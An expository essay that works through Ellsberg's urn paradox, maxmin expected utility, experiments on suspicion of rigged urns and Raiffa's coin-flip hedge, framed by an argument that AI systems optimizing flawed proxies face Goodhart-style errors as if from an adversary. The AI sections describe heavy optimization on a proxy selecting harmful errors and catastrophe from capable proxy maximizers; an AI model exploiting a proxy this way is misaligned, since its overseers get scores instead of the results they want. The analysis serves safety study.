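# Optimization pressure as a self-generated adversary, and the case for worst-case caution

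## Ellsberg's urn, worst-case choice and flawed proxies

In decision theory, ambiguity is uncertainty in which the chances of the outcomes are unknown. A fair coin toss is uncertain but not ambiguous, because heads has a known chance of one half. How well a newly elected president will perform is ambiguous. Many people will give something up to avoid ambiguity, and economists and philosophers have disagreed since the early 1960s about whether that is a mistake.

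Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety have a different worry. Many AI systems search a large number of options for the one with the highest score, and the score is only a stand-in for what the designers want. According to an argument that connects the two subjects, such a system is like somebody betting on an urn that an opponent has filled, because its own search picks out the options on which the score is most wrong. The conclusion is that the system should choose by the worst case, even if an ordinary person should not.

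### The urn and the four bets

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the economist Daniel Ellsberg imagined an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, and the bettor does not know how many are black, which could be any number from 0 to 60. Someone will draw one ball at random. The bettor first chooses between a bet that pays $100 on red and one that pays $100 on black. Then, with the same urn, the bettor chooses between $100 on "red or yellow" and $100 on "black or yellow".

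Most people take red in the first pair and "black or yellow" in the second. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, a survey by Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), reports that experiments have confirmed this pattern. It also gives the usual explanation, which is that both times people pick the bet whose chance of winning they know. Red has exactly a 1/3 chance, while black could have any chance from 0 to 2/3. "Black or yellow" has exactly a 2/3 chance, while "red or yellow" could have any chance from 1/3 to 1. Ambiguity aversion is this preference for known chances over comparable unknown ones, whichever way the bet is framed.

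The trouble is that no probability for black fits both choices:

- Preferring red to black means P(red) > P(black).
- Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red).

Ordinary dislike of risk cannot explain this. All four bets pay either 100 dollars or nothing, so however a person values money, the better bet is the one more likely to win.

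The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage had made central to his theory of rational choice. Under this principle, if two bets pay the same amount in some event, the size of that amount should not affect which bet a person prefers. If yellow is drawn, both bets in the first pair pay nothing and both bets in the second pay 100 dollars. Someone who prefers red to black should therefore also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

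Ellsberg put this conflict to a number of people, and several, including the economist Paul Samuelson, sided with the principle. Others kept their choices after thinking them over, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last asked him. This informal questioning of colleagues doesn't show how common each reaction is, but it does make it hard to attribute the pattern to carelessness. Ellsberg also reported that many people still bet on red after one red ball is removed from the urn. Red then has 29 chances in 89, and a person with no reason to favour black or yellow would give each of them 30 in 89, so staying with red costs about 1.12 dollars in expected winnings.

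### Expected utility and the maxmin rule

The standard rule for choice under uncertainty is to maximize expected utility. Let *f* be an option, *s* a possible state of the world (here, the colour of the ball), *p* a probability distribution over the states, and *u* a measure of how good an outcome is. The expected utility of the option is

$$EU_p(f) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(f(s))$$

and the rule selects the option for which this number is highest. It needs one distribution *p*, and the usual choices at the urn fit none.

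The best-known alternative comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. They suggested that a person facing an unknown urn has too little information to settle on one distribution, and so keeps a whole set *C* of them in play and values each bet at its lowest expected utility over the set. This is maxmin expected utility, or the worst-case rule:

$$\text{choose } f \text{ to maximize } \min_{p \in C} EU_p(f)$$

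If *C* has only one member, the rule is ordinary expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved that some *u* and some set *C* represent a person's preferences this way exactly when those preferences satisfy a certain list of axioms. The list replaces the full sure-thing principle with a weaker requirement and adds an axiom of uncertainty aversion.

To apply the rule to the urn, let winning have utility 1 and losing utility 0, so that expected utility equals the chance of winning. Let *C* contain every distribution that the urn's description allows.

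| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest chance | Urn that produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | any |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 | no black balls |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 | no yellow balls |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | any |

The worst-case chance of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black. It is 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". Most people choose the bet with the higher worst-case chance in each pair.

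The rule compares bets by their lowest expected utility, not their lowest payoff. Every one of the four bets can end with no money, so a rule that compared only the worst payoffs would rank them all equal, as Ellsberg pointed out. Following the rule also doesn't mean believing that the urn is a bad one, because no single urn is worst for both black and "red or yellow". The urn that is worst for black has no black balls, and in that urn "red or yellow" is certain to win. Ellsberg described the attitude as conservatism and wrote that such a person "does not actually expect the worst".

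Worst-case choice depends heavily on which distributions *C* contains. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, discusses the standard complaint that the rule is too cautious, using a simpler urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion. If *C* contains every possible proportion, a bet on black from that urn ranks below a bet on black from an urn with one black ball and 99 white ones, which Hill calls extreme caution. If *C* contains only proportions of black from 0.4 to 0.6, the ranking reverses.

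Ellsberg's three-colour pattern does not require the extreme set either. Suppose the bettor thinks only urns with 25 to 35 black balls are possible. Black then has a lowest chance of 25/90, about 0.28, which is below red's 0.33. "Red or yellow" has a lowest chance of 55/90, about 0.61, which is below the 0.67 for "black or yellow". The same pattern follows from any set that includes at least one urn with fewer than 30 black balls and at least one with more.

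Ellsberg did not adopt pure maxmin, arguing that it ignores whatever evidence a person has. His rule scores each bet by a weighted average of its expected utility under the person's best estimate and its lowest expected utility. If the best estimate is equal numbers of black and yellow and gets a quarter of the weight, a bet on black scores 1/12 and a bet on red scores 1/3. If the estimate gets three quarters of the weight, black's score rises to 1/4. The person still prefers red, but less strongly as their confidence in the estimate grows.

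He also anticipated the objection from a follower of Savage that the best estimate already weights the bad possibilities by how likely they are, so giving them extra weight counts them twice. His cautious bettor answers that the estimate would be good enough for a bet of pennies, but that when the stakes are important, it also matters how much one might reasonably expect to lose.

Ellsberg's list of questions a bettor might ask includes "What is the likelihood that the experimenter has rigged this urn?" If the urn is rigged, someone who gains when the bettor loses chose its contents. Ellsberg treated this suspicion as one more piece of evidence to weigh in forming an estimate, whereas the argument about AI starts from it.

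### Proxies, errors and optimization pressure

The other half of the argument is about scores that stand in for a goal. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes a university department that wants to do good research but counts publications because quality is hard to measure. At first, the count and the research improve together. But time is limited, so the department starts to give up qualities the count leaves out, such as each paper's originality and significance. Eventually it publishes many variations of one paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

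Good research is the *true value* here, the thing really wanted. The publication count is the *proxy*, the measurable stand-in that the department optimizes. The *error* of an option is its proxy score minus its true value, with both on a common scale. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the same relation as M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy. A positive error makes an option look better than it is. A negative error can lead the department to pass over a good option because it looks worse than it is.

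*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a search favours high proxy scores. One way to measure it is to count the options the search compares before taking the best. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, instead use a threshold *c*. The search keeps only states whose proxy score is at least *c*, and raising *c* raises the pressure.

A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) puts numbers on these terms. A text generator can give three outputs to a prompt:

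| Output | How often it appears | True value | Proxy score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

The proxy ranks the two common outputs correctly, so it looks sound in ordinary use. But it gives the highest score to the rare third output, which is the worst of the three and the only one with a positive error.

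The search can also draw several outputs and keep the one that scores highest on the proxy. With a single draw, the average true value is 0.74. With four draws it rises to 0.84, because the search usually finds the first output and rarely the third. With ten draws it is 0.81. With a hundred, the search finds the third output 87 per cent of the time and keeps it whenever it does, so the average falls to 0.47. Only the optimization pressure changes, while the proxy stays the same. These figures are invented, and with a different proxy the average could keep rising or level off without ever falling.

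*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar contrast for agents. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. An agent of sufficiently limited capability can still improve on the status quo if it has a suitable proxy. Neth argues that AI warrants particular concern because developers often train these systems under heavy optimization pressure, and because a system used worldwide can do more harm than one person pursuing a bad target.

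### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms in place, the argument has four premises.

1. Caution is rational when the urn may be rigged against the chooser.
2. Hard search on a flawed proxy selects harmful errors.
3. The optimizer therefore faces errors as if an opponent had placed them.
4. A person at an ordinary urn faces no such selection.

*Conclusion:* the optimizer has good reason to use the worst-case rule, and the person does not.

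The most familiar part of the argument is the suspicion that the urn is rigged. If the man who pays out the winnings also filled the urn, and expected a bet on black, he would have left out the black balls. The chance of drawing black would then be 0, the lowest possible, so judging the bet by its worst case would give the right answer, even though that rule looks arbitrary for an ordinary urn. This does not show how far such suspicion explains people's choices in experiments.

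Manheim and Garrabrant describe the basic mechanism behind the claim about search, one of four they distinguish. Whoever selects on a proxy also selects on the difference between the proxy and the goal. This alone does not justify the word "harmful", because an overrated option can still be the best one available. The choice is then good even though the forecast was wrong. Supporting the premise requires cases like the hundred draws above, where harder search leaves less true value.

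The argument's central idea is the *self-generated adversary*, meaning that an optimizer's own search harms it as an opponent would, even if nobody wishes it ill. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes earlier work as finding that the gap between proxy and truth widens with optimization pressure and is a property of the proxy, regardless of the optimizer's intent. However, an opponent would select the option with the lowest true value, while the search selects the one with the highest proxy score. These happen to be the same option in the three-output example. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the word "adversarial" for failures caused by another agent with different goals, so the premise must mean that the damage is similar even though the cause differs.

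Whoever fills an ordinary urn does so without regard to the bets, and the bettor's choice between two options doesn't change the balls. The premise is about this bettor and not about people in general, because Neth's department also consists of people, and their search ran into the errors of their own proxy.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises without a further step, because caution can take more than one form. A suspicious bettor could keep to expected utility and bet on red because they give black a low probability. To justify the worst-case rule specifically, we have to show that a search over a flawed proxy calls for a minimum over a set of distributions, and specify which distributions belong in the set. The following sections test each premise and this further step, starting with the rigged urn.

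## The rigged urn: when suspicion makes caution rational

Two people might have different reasons for refusing to bet on an urn they know little about. One dislikes unknown odds, even if she is sure that nobody has tampered with the balls. The other doesn't mind unknown odds but suspects that somebody has left out the balls that would make him win. Someone who saw only their bets might not be able to tell which reason each person had.

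The woman's reluctance is ambiguity aversion, a preference she shares with Ellsberg's conservative bettor. The man is reluctant because he suspects the urn is rigged, and he can include that suspicion in his estimate of the chances and then maximize expected utility as usual. The argument's first premise, that caution is rational when the urn may be rigged, is easy to accept in his case. But the worst-case rule was meant for people like her, so it matters which of them the premise supports.

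### How much suspicion it takes

Ellsberg also described a version of his experiment with two colours and two urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds 100 balls, and the bettor does not know how many are red. Most people would rather bet on red from the known urn than on red from the unknown one, and they make the same choice when the winning colour is black.

Suppose a bettor gives probability *s* to the possibility that somebody has removed every ball of the colour they are betting on, and otherwise thinks the two colours equally likely to come up. Their chance of winning with the unknown urn is

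$$s \cdot 0 + (1-s)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{1-s}{2}$$

The known urn gives them a 1/2 chance of winning, so it is the better bet for any *s* above zero. If they also give probability *t* to a friendly filler having put in only their colour, their chance with the unknown urn becomes (1 − *s* + *t*)/2. They should then prefer the known urn exactly when they think hostile rigging is more likely than friendly rigging, which is a natural belief when the person who filled the urn also pays out the winnings.

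A small suspicion is enough to explain why people choose bets with seemingly worse odds. Ellsberg reported that many people still prefer to bet on red from the known urn even if it has only 49 red balls to 51 black. That is the better bet if the suspicion *s* is above 2 per cent. In the three-colour urn with one red ball removed, red is the better bet if *s* is above 1 in 30.

A suspicion should also respond to evidence about the urn. Ellsberg considered a bettor who has drawn one red ball and one black ball from the unknown urn. He found that the usual choices hardly changed, although people would pay somewhat more for the unknown urn than before. If the bettor suspected that the urn had no red balls, the sample refutes that suspicion, and the bettor should stop caring which urn they use.

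A subtler suspicion remains after the sample. Suppose the bettor gave probability 0.1 to an urn with only 10 red balls in 100, and 0.9 to an even one. Two draws with replacement produce one ball of each colour with probability 0.18 from the rigged urn and 0.5 from the even one. By Bayes' rule, the suspicion falls from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent, and the chance of winning on red rises from 0.46 to about 0.485. The bettor still prefers the known urn, but would give up less to have it. Ellsberg's conservative bettor also becomes less reluctant as evidence accumulates, so a decline in reluctance doesn't show whether the reluctance comes from a taste or a belief.

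### Against both colours at once

The words "the colour they are betting on" create a difficulty for the formula. If the filler has removed the red balls, black is certain to win. Once the contents of the urn are settled, the chances of red and black add up to 1, so nobody can consistently think that both are below 1/2. Suspicion about one particular colour therefore explains half of the usual pattern but contradicts the other half. People don't seem to suspect one particular colour anyway, since Ellsberg found that they were typically indifferent between red and black when both bets were on the unknown urn. Suspicion can explain the whole pattern only if bettors think the urn is rigged against whichever colour they pick.

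This could happen in several ways. Kadane (1992), in *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation*, points out that the expectation in "expected utility" depends on the bettor's beliefs, which can include beliefs about the person making the offers. If the bettor gives some positive probability to strategic behaviour by that person, the usual choices are not a paradox. Kadane says the same of the Allais paradox, in which people's choices conflict with expected utility even though all the chances are known. The bettor might suspect, for example, that the experimenter will cheat by settling the bets with a different procedure from the one they described. This can hurt a bet on red as easily as a bet on black, so (1 − *s*)/2 applies to both.

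The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res in 2014, gives the bettor a fresh urn for the second pair of three-colour bets. Someone hostile filling the urns can then leave the black balls out of the first and the yellow balls out of the second. If the bettor assigns probability *s* to this rigging, the chance of winning is (1 − *s*)/3 on black and 1/3 on red. In the second pair, it is (2 − *s*)/3 on "red or yellow" and 2/3 on "black or yellow". The cautious bet is therefore better by *s*/3 in both pairs under a single consistent belief.

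Soares grants the point in general. A Bayesian (someone who holds a single probability distribution and maximizes expected utility) will pick the cautious bets if they think the bets come from an adversary who chooses the number of black balls. He warns against treating this as support for ambiguity aversion, because a Bayesian who is indifferent to the unknown urn doesn't suspect an adversary. Someone who feels wary of that urn may overlook this difference and decide that Bayesian reasoning is missing something.

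A bet can also be stacked against the bettor because somebody chose which bet to offer. Soares imagines a tennis match in which one player is far better than the other, but the bettor doesn't know which. A bookie offers even odds on Zara. The offer is evidence that Zara is the weaker player, just as an offer on her opponent would have been evidence that the opponent was weaker.

Morris (1997) models this in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*. Two people each hold some private evidence about whether a Republican will win an election, and a bet goes ahead only if both accept it. If neither had private evidence, any difference in their opinions would leave some odds at which both would bet. Because they do have it, each must assume that the other will accept only when the other's evidence favors the other's side of the bet. In Morris's main example, they never bet unless one person's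 initial odds on a Republican win are more than four times the other's. If those odds are 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, and the bet is at even money, each accepts only when their own evidence supports their side.

These people refuse to bet either way over a range of odds, which looks like ambiguity aversion, yet they are maximizing expected utility. In another of Morris's examples, where each person sees one of two signals, the effect is so strong that someone with a discouraging signal would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens, but not 65. At 70 cents the other person sells whatever their signal, but at 65 cents they sell only if their signal is also discouraging.

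Morris acknowledges that this explanation has a limit. If the experimenter offers every bet, on both colours and both urns, and lets the bettor take any of them, the offer reveals nothing about the unknown urn, so the bettor has no strategic reason to avoid it. Many people still avoid it, and Morris suggests that they are following a sensible habit where it doesn't apply. In ordinary life, a person who invites you to bet either way probably knows something you don't.

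### The bettor and the filler as opponents

The statistician Hans Schneeweiss had proposed a more thorough treatment decades earlier, in *Spieltheoretische Analyse des Ellsberg-Paradoxons* (1968). He modeled the experiment as a zero-sum game, in which the bettor's gain is the filler's loss, and worked out the choices that guarantee the bettor the most. Dominiak and Duersch recount in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games* (2015) that he developed this approach in that paper and another from 1973.

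The bettor's move in this game is a pair of bets, one from each of the two choices. Dominiak and Duersch use an urn with 10 red balls and 20 others, *n* of them black and the rest yellow. Each bet has its own draw, with the ball going back in between. The expected number of wins from each pair is:

| Pair of bets | Expected wins | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, then "black or yellow" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
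| Black, then "red or yellow" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red, then "red or yellow" | (40 − *n*)/30 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Black, then "black or yellow" | (20 + *n*)/30 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The top row shows the usual choices, which average at least one win however the urn is filled. The bottom two rows show bets that one of the unknown colours is more common than the other, and a hostile filler who anticipates them can cut their average to 2/3 of a win.

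Dominiak and Duersch look for Nash equilibria, combinations of moves in which neither player can gain by changing only their own move. In the hostile game, the filler puts in 10 black and 10 yellow balls, because the bettor could exploit any other mix, and the bettor makes the usual choices. Both players maximize expected utility throughout, so these choices don't require a dislike of ambiguity.

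However, the equilibrium allows the usual choices without making them strictly better. Against an even mix, all four pairs are worth one win on average. The second row is also as safe as the first, because black and "red or yellow" are opposite bets, and any change in the mix that hurts one helps the other. Dominiak and Duersch exclude that pair because a filler who is not risk neutral would want to change the mix in response to it. The pair therefore survives as an equilibrium only in a special case. This is a weaker reason for caution than the one in the formula, where the known urn is strictly better.

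In *Resolving the Ellsberg Paradox by Assuming that People Evaluate Repetitive Sampling*, Schneeweiss (1999) later offered an explanation with no opponent, supposing that people picture many draws from the urn and think about their average winnings. The average settles at 1/3 for a bet on red and at the unknown share of black balls for a bet on black. If black and yellow seem equally likely, both averages have the same expected value, but black's is riskier, so a risk-averse person prefers red. The same reasoning leads them to choose "black or yellow". This explains both choices with a single belief and no suspicion, but, as Schneeweiss admits, it requires people to misunderstand the experiment, which has only one draw.

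### Testing for suspicion in the laboratory

Ellsberg meant to rule all this out. In his doctoral thesis, as quoted by Dominiak and Duersch, he stipulates that the bettor doesn't know who determined the contents of the unknown urn, how, or why, but does know that it was not the person offering the bets. The bettor should imagine that this person "knows no more about the contents" than the bettor does, so that the offers carry no information. Under those conditions, a preference for the known chances would be hard to explain by suspicion.

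Dominiak and Duersch know of no experiment that fully meets the condition. In the standard set-up, the experimenter fills the urn and pays the winnings, so a participant could reasonably see the experimenter as an opponent. Dominiak and Duersch tested whether participants do by keeping the urn the same and varying what whoever filled it stood to gain.

In the experiment, at the University of Heidelberg, 104 people made the bets. In two of the three treatments, each of these deciders had an anonymous partner who filled the urn with 10 red balls and 20 others, chosen from 20 black and 20 yellow. The decider then made the two usual choices, for 4 euros each. The friendly partner received whatever the decider won, while the hostile partner started with 12 euros and lost whatever the decider won. In the third treatment, the experimenter filled the urn and the instructions didn't say how.

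| Who filled the urn | Deciders | Chose the known chances both times |
|---|---|---|
| Partner who gains when the decider wins | 31 | 22.6% |
| Partner who loses when the decider wins | 33 | 48.5% |
| Experimenter | 40 | 57.5% |

Dominiak and Duersch compared the treatments with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatments had no effect. That probability was 0.039 for the friendly partner versus the hostile partner and 0.004 for the friendly partner versus the experimenter. It was 0.486 for the hostile partner versus the experimenter, so there is no sign of a difference between those two.

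Deciders had the same information about the colours in every treatment. If a fixed taste for known chances fully explained their choices, the shares should have been about equal across treatments. Dominiak and Duersch infer that people treat the standard experiment as a game against the experimenter, and that its results don't refute expected utility unless Ellsberg's conditions hold.

The fillers also behaved strategically. Friendly ones were more likely than hostile ones to use either all black balls or no black balls (p = 0.023), which gives a partner who guesses the colour the best chance of winning. But the deciders guessed badly, as 62.5 per cent of those who tried to match a colour backed black, while only 52.9 per cent of the fillers who tried to match had used it.

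That attempt at matching complicates the comparison. A friendly partner removes the reason for suspicion, but also adds a reason to bet on an unknown colour, because the partner may have filled the urn with it. Some deciders who were never suspicious may have given up the known chances out of hope. The similar results for the hostile partner and the experimenter are also weak evidence, because a test with only 73 people in the two groups could easily miss a real difference.

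Facing a hostile partner, 45.5 per cent of deciders chose red and then "red or yellow", or black and then "black or yellow". A hostile partner filling the urn can exploit these pairs, and the equilibrium in pure strategies (those without randomizing) does not predict them. Dominiak and Duersch think it implausible that so many people were randomizing, and conclude that some probably ignored the partner. They add that this does not support theories of ambiguity aversion, since a person who ignores the partner and bets this way is acting on an ordinary probability.

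The published version of the study, *Interactive Ellsberg tasks* (Dominiak and Duersch, 2019), concludes more modestly that at least a quarter of the participants saw the situation as interactive, and that the others behaved as models of ambiguity predict. A quarter is about the gap between the friendly and hostile treatments. That gap shows that suspicion affects these choices, but much of the behavior could still reflect taste.

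### Fillers with nothing at stake

In a cleaner test, the people who fill the urn wouldn't care whether the bettor wins. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, comes close to this, though the concern there is the experimenter's knowledge rather than sabotage. In the standard experiment, the experimenter knows, or could know, what is in the urn, and people have good reason to avoid betting against someone better informed. Chen has participants generate the uncertainty themselves, so the experimenter has no such advantage.

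In the first experiment, 418 people in Zurich took part over 16 sessions. Each chose one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley, to send to everybody else. The choice did not affect the sender's own winnings. Participants could then bet on a fair coin or on which symbol most of the others had sent. The chances were known only for the coin. In 14 of the 16 sessions, people preferred to bet on the symbols.

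In this experiment, participants stated how much each bet was worth to them but had no direct reward for answering accurately. So Chen ran a second experiment in which people were paid according to the bet they chose. Each participant had a virtual urn containing one ball for every other participant, marked with the symbol that person had sent. The experimenter flipped the coin in public. Again, more people bet on the symbols than on the coin, reversing the usual result.

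Chen concludes that very few people, if any, are ambiguity averse to an economically meaningful extent. The results also fit a weaker reading, which he mentions himself, that participants may have mildly disliked unknown chances but accepted them because the odds looked better. A participant could choose either symbol, so anyone with an opinion about which was more popular had a bet that looked better than a coin toss. In one session 60 per cent of participants sent the same symbol, and a person who guessed which one could expect to win about 60 per cent of the time. Participants did have such opinions. In the first experiment, those who sent a given symbol were far more likely to bet on it, presumably because they expected others to think as they did.

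Other attempts to remove the opponent have had mixed results. Chen describes an experiment by Oechssler and Roomets (2015), who dropped balls through an irregular board of nails to determine the urn's contents. Student volunteers had hammered in the nails without knowing what the board was for, so nobody could have arranged the outcome. A majority of participants still avoided the unknown chances, at about the usual rate. Chen objects that participants were told the procedure was meant to be unpredictable, which might have put them off. He also cites a 2020 study by Li, Turmunkh and Wakker in which fellow participants filled the urn and people showed no aversion.

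The result hardest to explain by suspicion comes from *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (2023), an experiment with 708 people representative of the US population. Participants chose between a bet with known chances and an ambiguous bet that always had a larger chance of winning, and 55 per cent chose the bet with known chances. The experiment's design indicates that misunderstanding was not the main reason.

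An unknown urn can be the safer choice. Suppose a bettor draws two balls, with replacement, from an urn of two colours and wins if they match. If a share *p* of the balls is red, the chance of winning is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.5 for an even urn and 0.58 for one with 30 per cent red. An even mix is the worst a hostile filler can do to the bettor, so suspicion about the contents is no reason to prefer an urn known to be even.

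Some people seem to prefer known chances for reasons that suspicion about the urn cannot explain. The worst-case rule doesn't describe this preference either, because someone following it would never reject a bet that is better under every distribution. Whether the preference is a bias is a separate question from whether suspicion is reasonable.

### What a suspicious bettor will pay

Suspicion can make caution rational under expected utility theory. The bettor assigns a probability to the possibility that someone filled the urn to make them lose, then maximizes expected utility as before. This justifies a specific amount of caution, which can be much less than the worst-case rule demands.

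In the two-colour case with *s* = 0.1, the unknown urn gives a bettor a 0.45 chance of winning, so they would prefer a known urn with 46 winning balls in 100, but not one with 44. The maxmin bettor in Hill's example, who treats every composition as possible, would prefer a known urn with even one winning ball in 100. The suspicious bettor would do the same only if *s* were above 0.98.

A maxmin bettor and a suspicious bettor also act differently when they can choose a side. Soares describes a coin that has already landed and may have been weighted. One bet wins 60 cents if it came up heads and loses 50 if it came up tails, and another does the reverse. A maxmin bettor who admits chances of heads from 0.4 to 0.6 values each bet at minus 6 cents and refuses both. If a stranger offers just one of the bets, a suspicious bettor who assigns probability *s* to the coin having been certain to land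 the wrong way will also refuse when *s* is above 1/11. But if both bets are freely available, a bettor with any single belief about the coin should take one, because the expected values add up to 10 cents whatever the chance of heads, so at least one bet must be worth 5 cents or more.

An AI optimizer is in the same position as this bettor if it suspects its proxy. It can lower its estimates of high-scoring options to allow for harmful errors, then pick the option with the highest corrected estimate. The argument supports the worst-case rule only if the search makes the bad case close to certain, or if the optimizer has no sound way to assign a value to *s*.

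## Why the order of moves matters, and what a coin flip can undo

A bettor can be certain that an enemy filled the urn and still have an even chance of winning. Suppose the enemy has to guess which of two colours the bettor will back, and fills the urn with only the other colour. If the guess is no better than chance, it will be wrong half the time, and then every ball in the urn is a winner.

The formula (1 − *s*)/2 for a rigged urn assumes that a hostile filler always leaves out the right colour. To drop that assumption, let *q* be the probability that a hostile filler predicts the bettor's colour correctly. The bettor loses for certain if the filler is hostile and right, wins for certain if the filler is hostile and wrong, and otherwise has a chance of 1/2:

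$$s\,q\cdot 0 + s(1-q)\cdot 1 + (1-s)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} + s\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-q\right)$$

| Probability that the filler is hostile | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.9 | *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| *s* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |

When *s* is 0.2 and the filler predicts correctly nine times in ten, the bettor wins with probability 0.42. When the filler can only guess, the probability is 0.50, the same as with a known even urn, however hostile the filler is. A filler who guesses worse than chance helps the bettor. The worst-case rule gives this bet a value of 0 if every mix is possible, but the probability of winning falls to 0 only when *s* and *q* are both 1.

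People may not be easy to predict in this way. In Dominiak and Duersch's experiment, 53.1 per cent of the deciders who bet on one of the two unknown colours chose black. A filler who knew only that figure and removed the black balls would have a *q* of about 0.53. Even if the bettor were sure that this filler was hostile, the formula would give a 0.47 chance of winning.

So hostility does damage only if the missing colour matches the bettor's colour more often than it would by chance, and the bettor has some control over how often they match.

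### Raiffa's coin

In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa published a comment on Ellsberg's paradox that became the standard argument against ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg (2001), in *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, the published form of his 1962 thesis, explains it with the two-colour urn. Suppose someone has already drawn the ball but nobody has looked at it. The bettor flips a fair coin and bets on red if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Whichever colour the ball is, the bettor has a 1/2 chance of having backed it, so the contents of the urn no longer affect the chance of winning.

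The coin sets *q* to 1/2 in the formula, because nobody can predict a fair coin more accurately than that. *s* then drops out. This works only if the filler finishes before the coin lands. A filler who could see the result before filling the urn would have a *q* of 1 again.

Raiffa tried the argument on his students at Harvard. At first, many would pay far more to bet on a colour of their choice with the known urn than with the unknown one, for example 35 dollars compared with 5. He reported that they eventually offered the same amount for both after he pointed out that they could flip a coin to choose the colour.

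Ellsberg accepted this result, and his own rule produces it. Suppose winning has utility 10 and losing has utility 0. Suppose also that the bettor's best estimate is an even urn, but the share of red could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4. A bet on either colour is then worth 5 on the best estimate and 2.5 in the worst case. If the rule weights the two equally, the bet is worth (5 + 2.5)/2 = 3.75. Flipping a coin between the two bets is worth 5, as much as a bet on the known urn. The rule therefore ranks the coin flip above both bets, which violates the independence axiom of expected utility. Under that axiom, a coin flip between two equally good bets is as good as either one.

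Ellsberg replied that the hedge requires a free choice of colour, and in his own examples the bettor never chooses both the colour and the urn. If Raiffa had offered only a bet on red from the unknown urn, Ellsberg thought the students might well have gone back to bidding 5 dollars. But he wrote that he would bid the full amount for that bet if he knew the person offering it had flipped a coin to decide between red and black. It doesn't matter who flips the coin, as long as the colour of the bet is unrelated to the urn's contents.

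### Before or after

Once the coin has landed heads, the bettor holds an ordinary bet on red from an unknown urn, which is what they wanted to avoid. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, point out that an ambiguity-averse person would now want to flip again, and then again, and might end up with the known urn. The hedge only helps someone who can commit to the result. Ellsberg denied having this problem, saying that after the flip he wouldn't pay even a dollar to exchange his bet for one on the known urn, because he would still know that a fair coin had selected it.

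The worst-case rule can support either attitude, depending on where the minimum goes. Let *p* be the share of red balls, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the coin comes after everything else has been settled, the rule takes the minimum over the mixture:

$$\min_{p}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the coin comes first, the rule takes a separate minimum for each bet that the coin might select:

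$$\tfrac{1}{2}\min_{p}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\min_{p}\,(1-p) = 0$$

Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, build a theory on this difference. In their example, a person who knows little about the weather in Athens or Beijing can bet on the temperature in either city. If a coin flipped before the weather is settled chooses the city, the person still ends up with an ambiguous bet, and now has two cities to think about instead of one. Akita and Nakamura argue that an ambiguity-averse person would dislike this coin flip but could welcome one made after the weather is settled.

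For a bettor who only suspects rigging, a coin flip protects equally well before or after the draw, as long as the urn has already been sealed. The second formula describes a different situation, in which nature picks the contents after seeing the result of the flip.

*Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) reports a general result of this kind in its abstract. People who follow the statistician Abraham Wald's approach to decisions, which includes a worst-case rule, may not have the preferences of expected utility maximizers, but they always choose as if they did. Kuzmics and colleagues explain that the result requires being able to randomize and to commit to the outcome. Someone who can do both doesn't need the choices that make the worst-case rule distinctive, unless the opponent moves last.

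### Offering people the hedge

This makes it hard to explain the usual choices as caution. If people avoid the unknown urn because they fear its worst case, they should welcome a coin flip that removes that worst case. But they might not think of the coin, might not follow the argument, or might not trust themselves to stick with the result. Kuzmics and colleagues designed an experiment to deal with these possibilities.

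At the University of California, Santa Barbara, 364 students each placed one bet on the colour of a ball and won 10 dollars if they guessed correctly. Box A held 49 white and 51 red balls. Box B held 100 green and yellow balls in unknown proportion. The students could bet on white, green or yellow, but not on red. Flipping a coin to choose between green and yellow is strictly better than betting on white, because it gives a 50 per cent chance of winning whatever Box B contains, while white gives 49 per cent.

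Some students could choose the coin as a fourth option, while the others could only imagine tossing one. A participant picked at random as monitor would draw the balls, show them to everyone and then toss the coin, and the experimenters would place the bet accordingly. This ensured that the toss came after the draw and that the students were bound by its result.

Some groups also watched short videos before choosing. One video went through the possible balls and showed that the coin wins half the time with either ball. The other went through the possible tosses and showed that the chance of winning is unknown after either heads or tails. Both videos were accurate, and neither recommended a choice.

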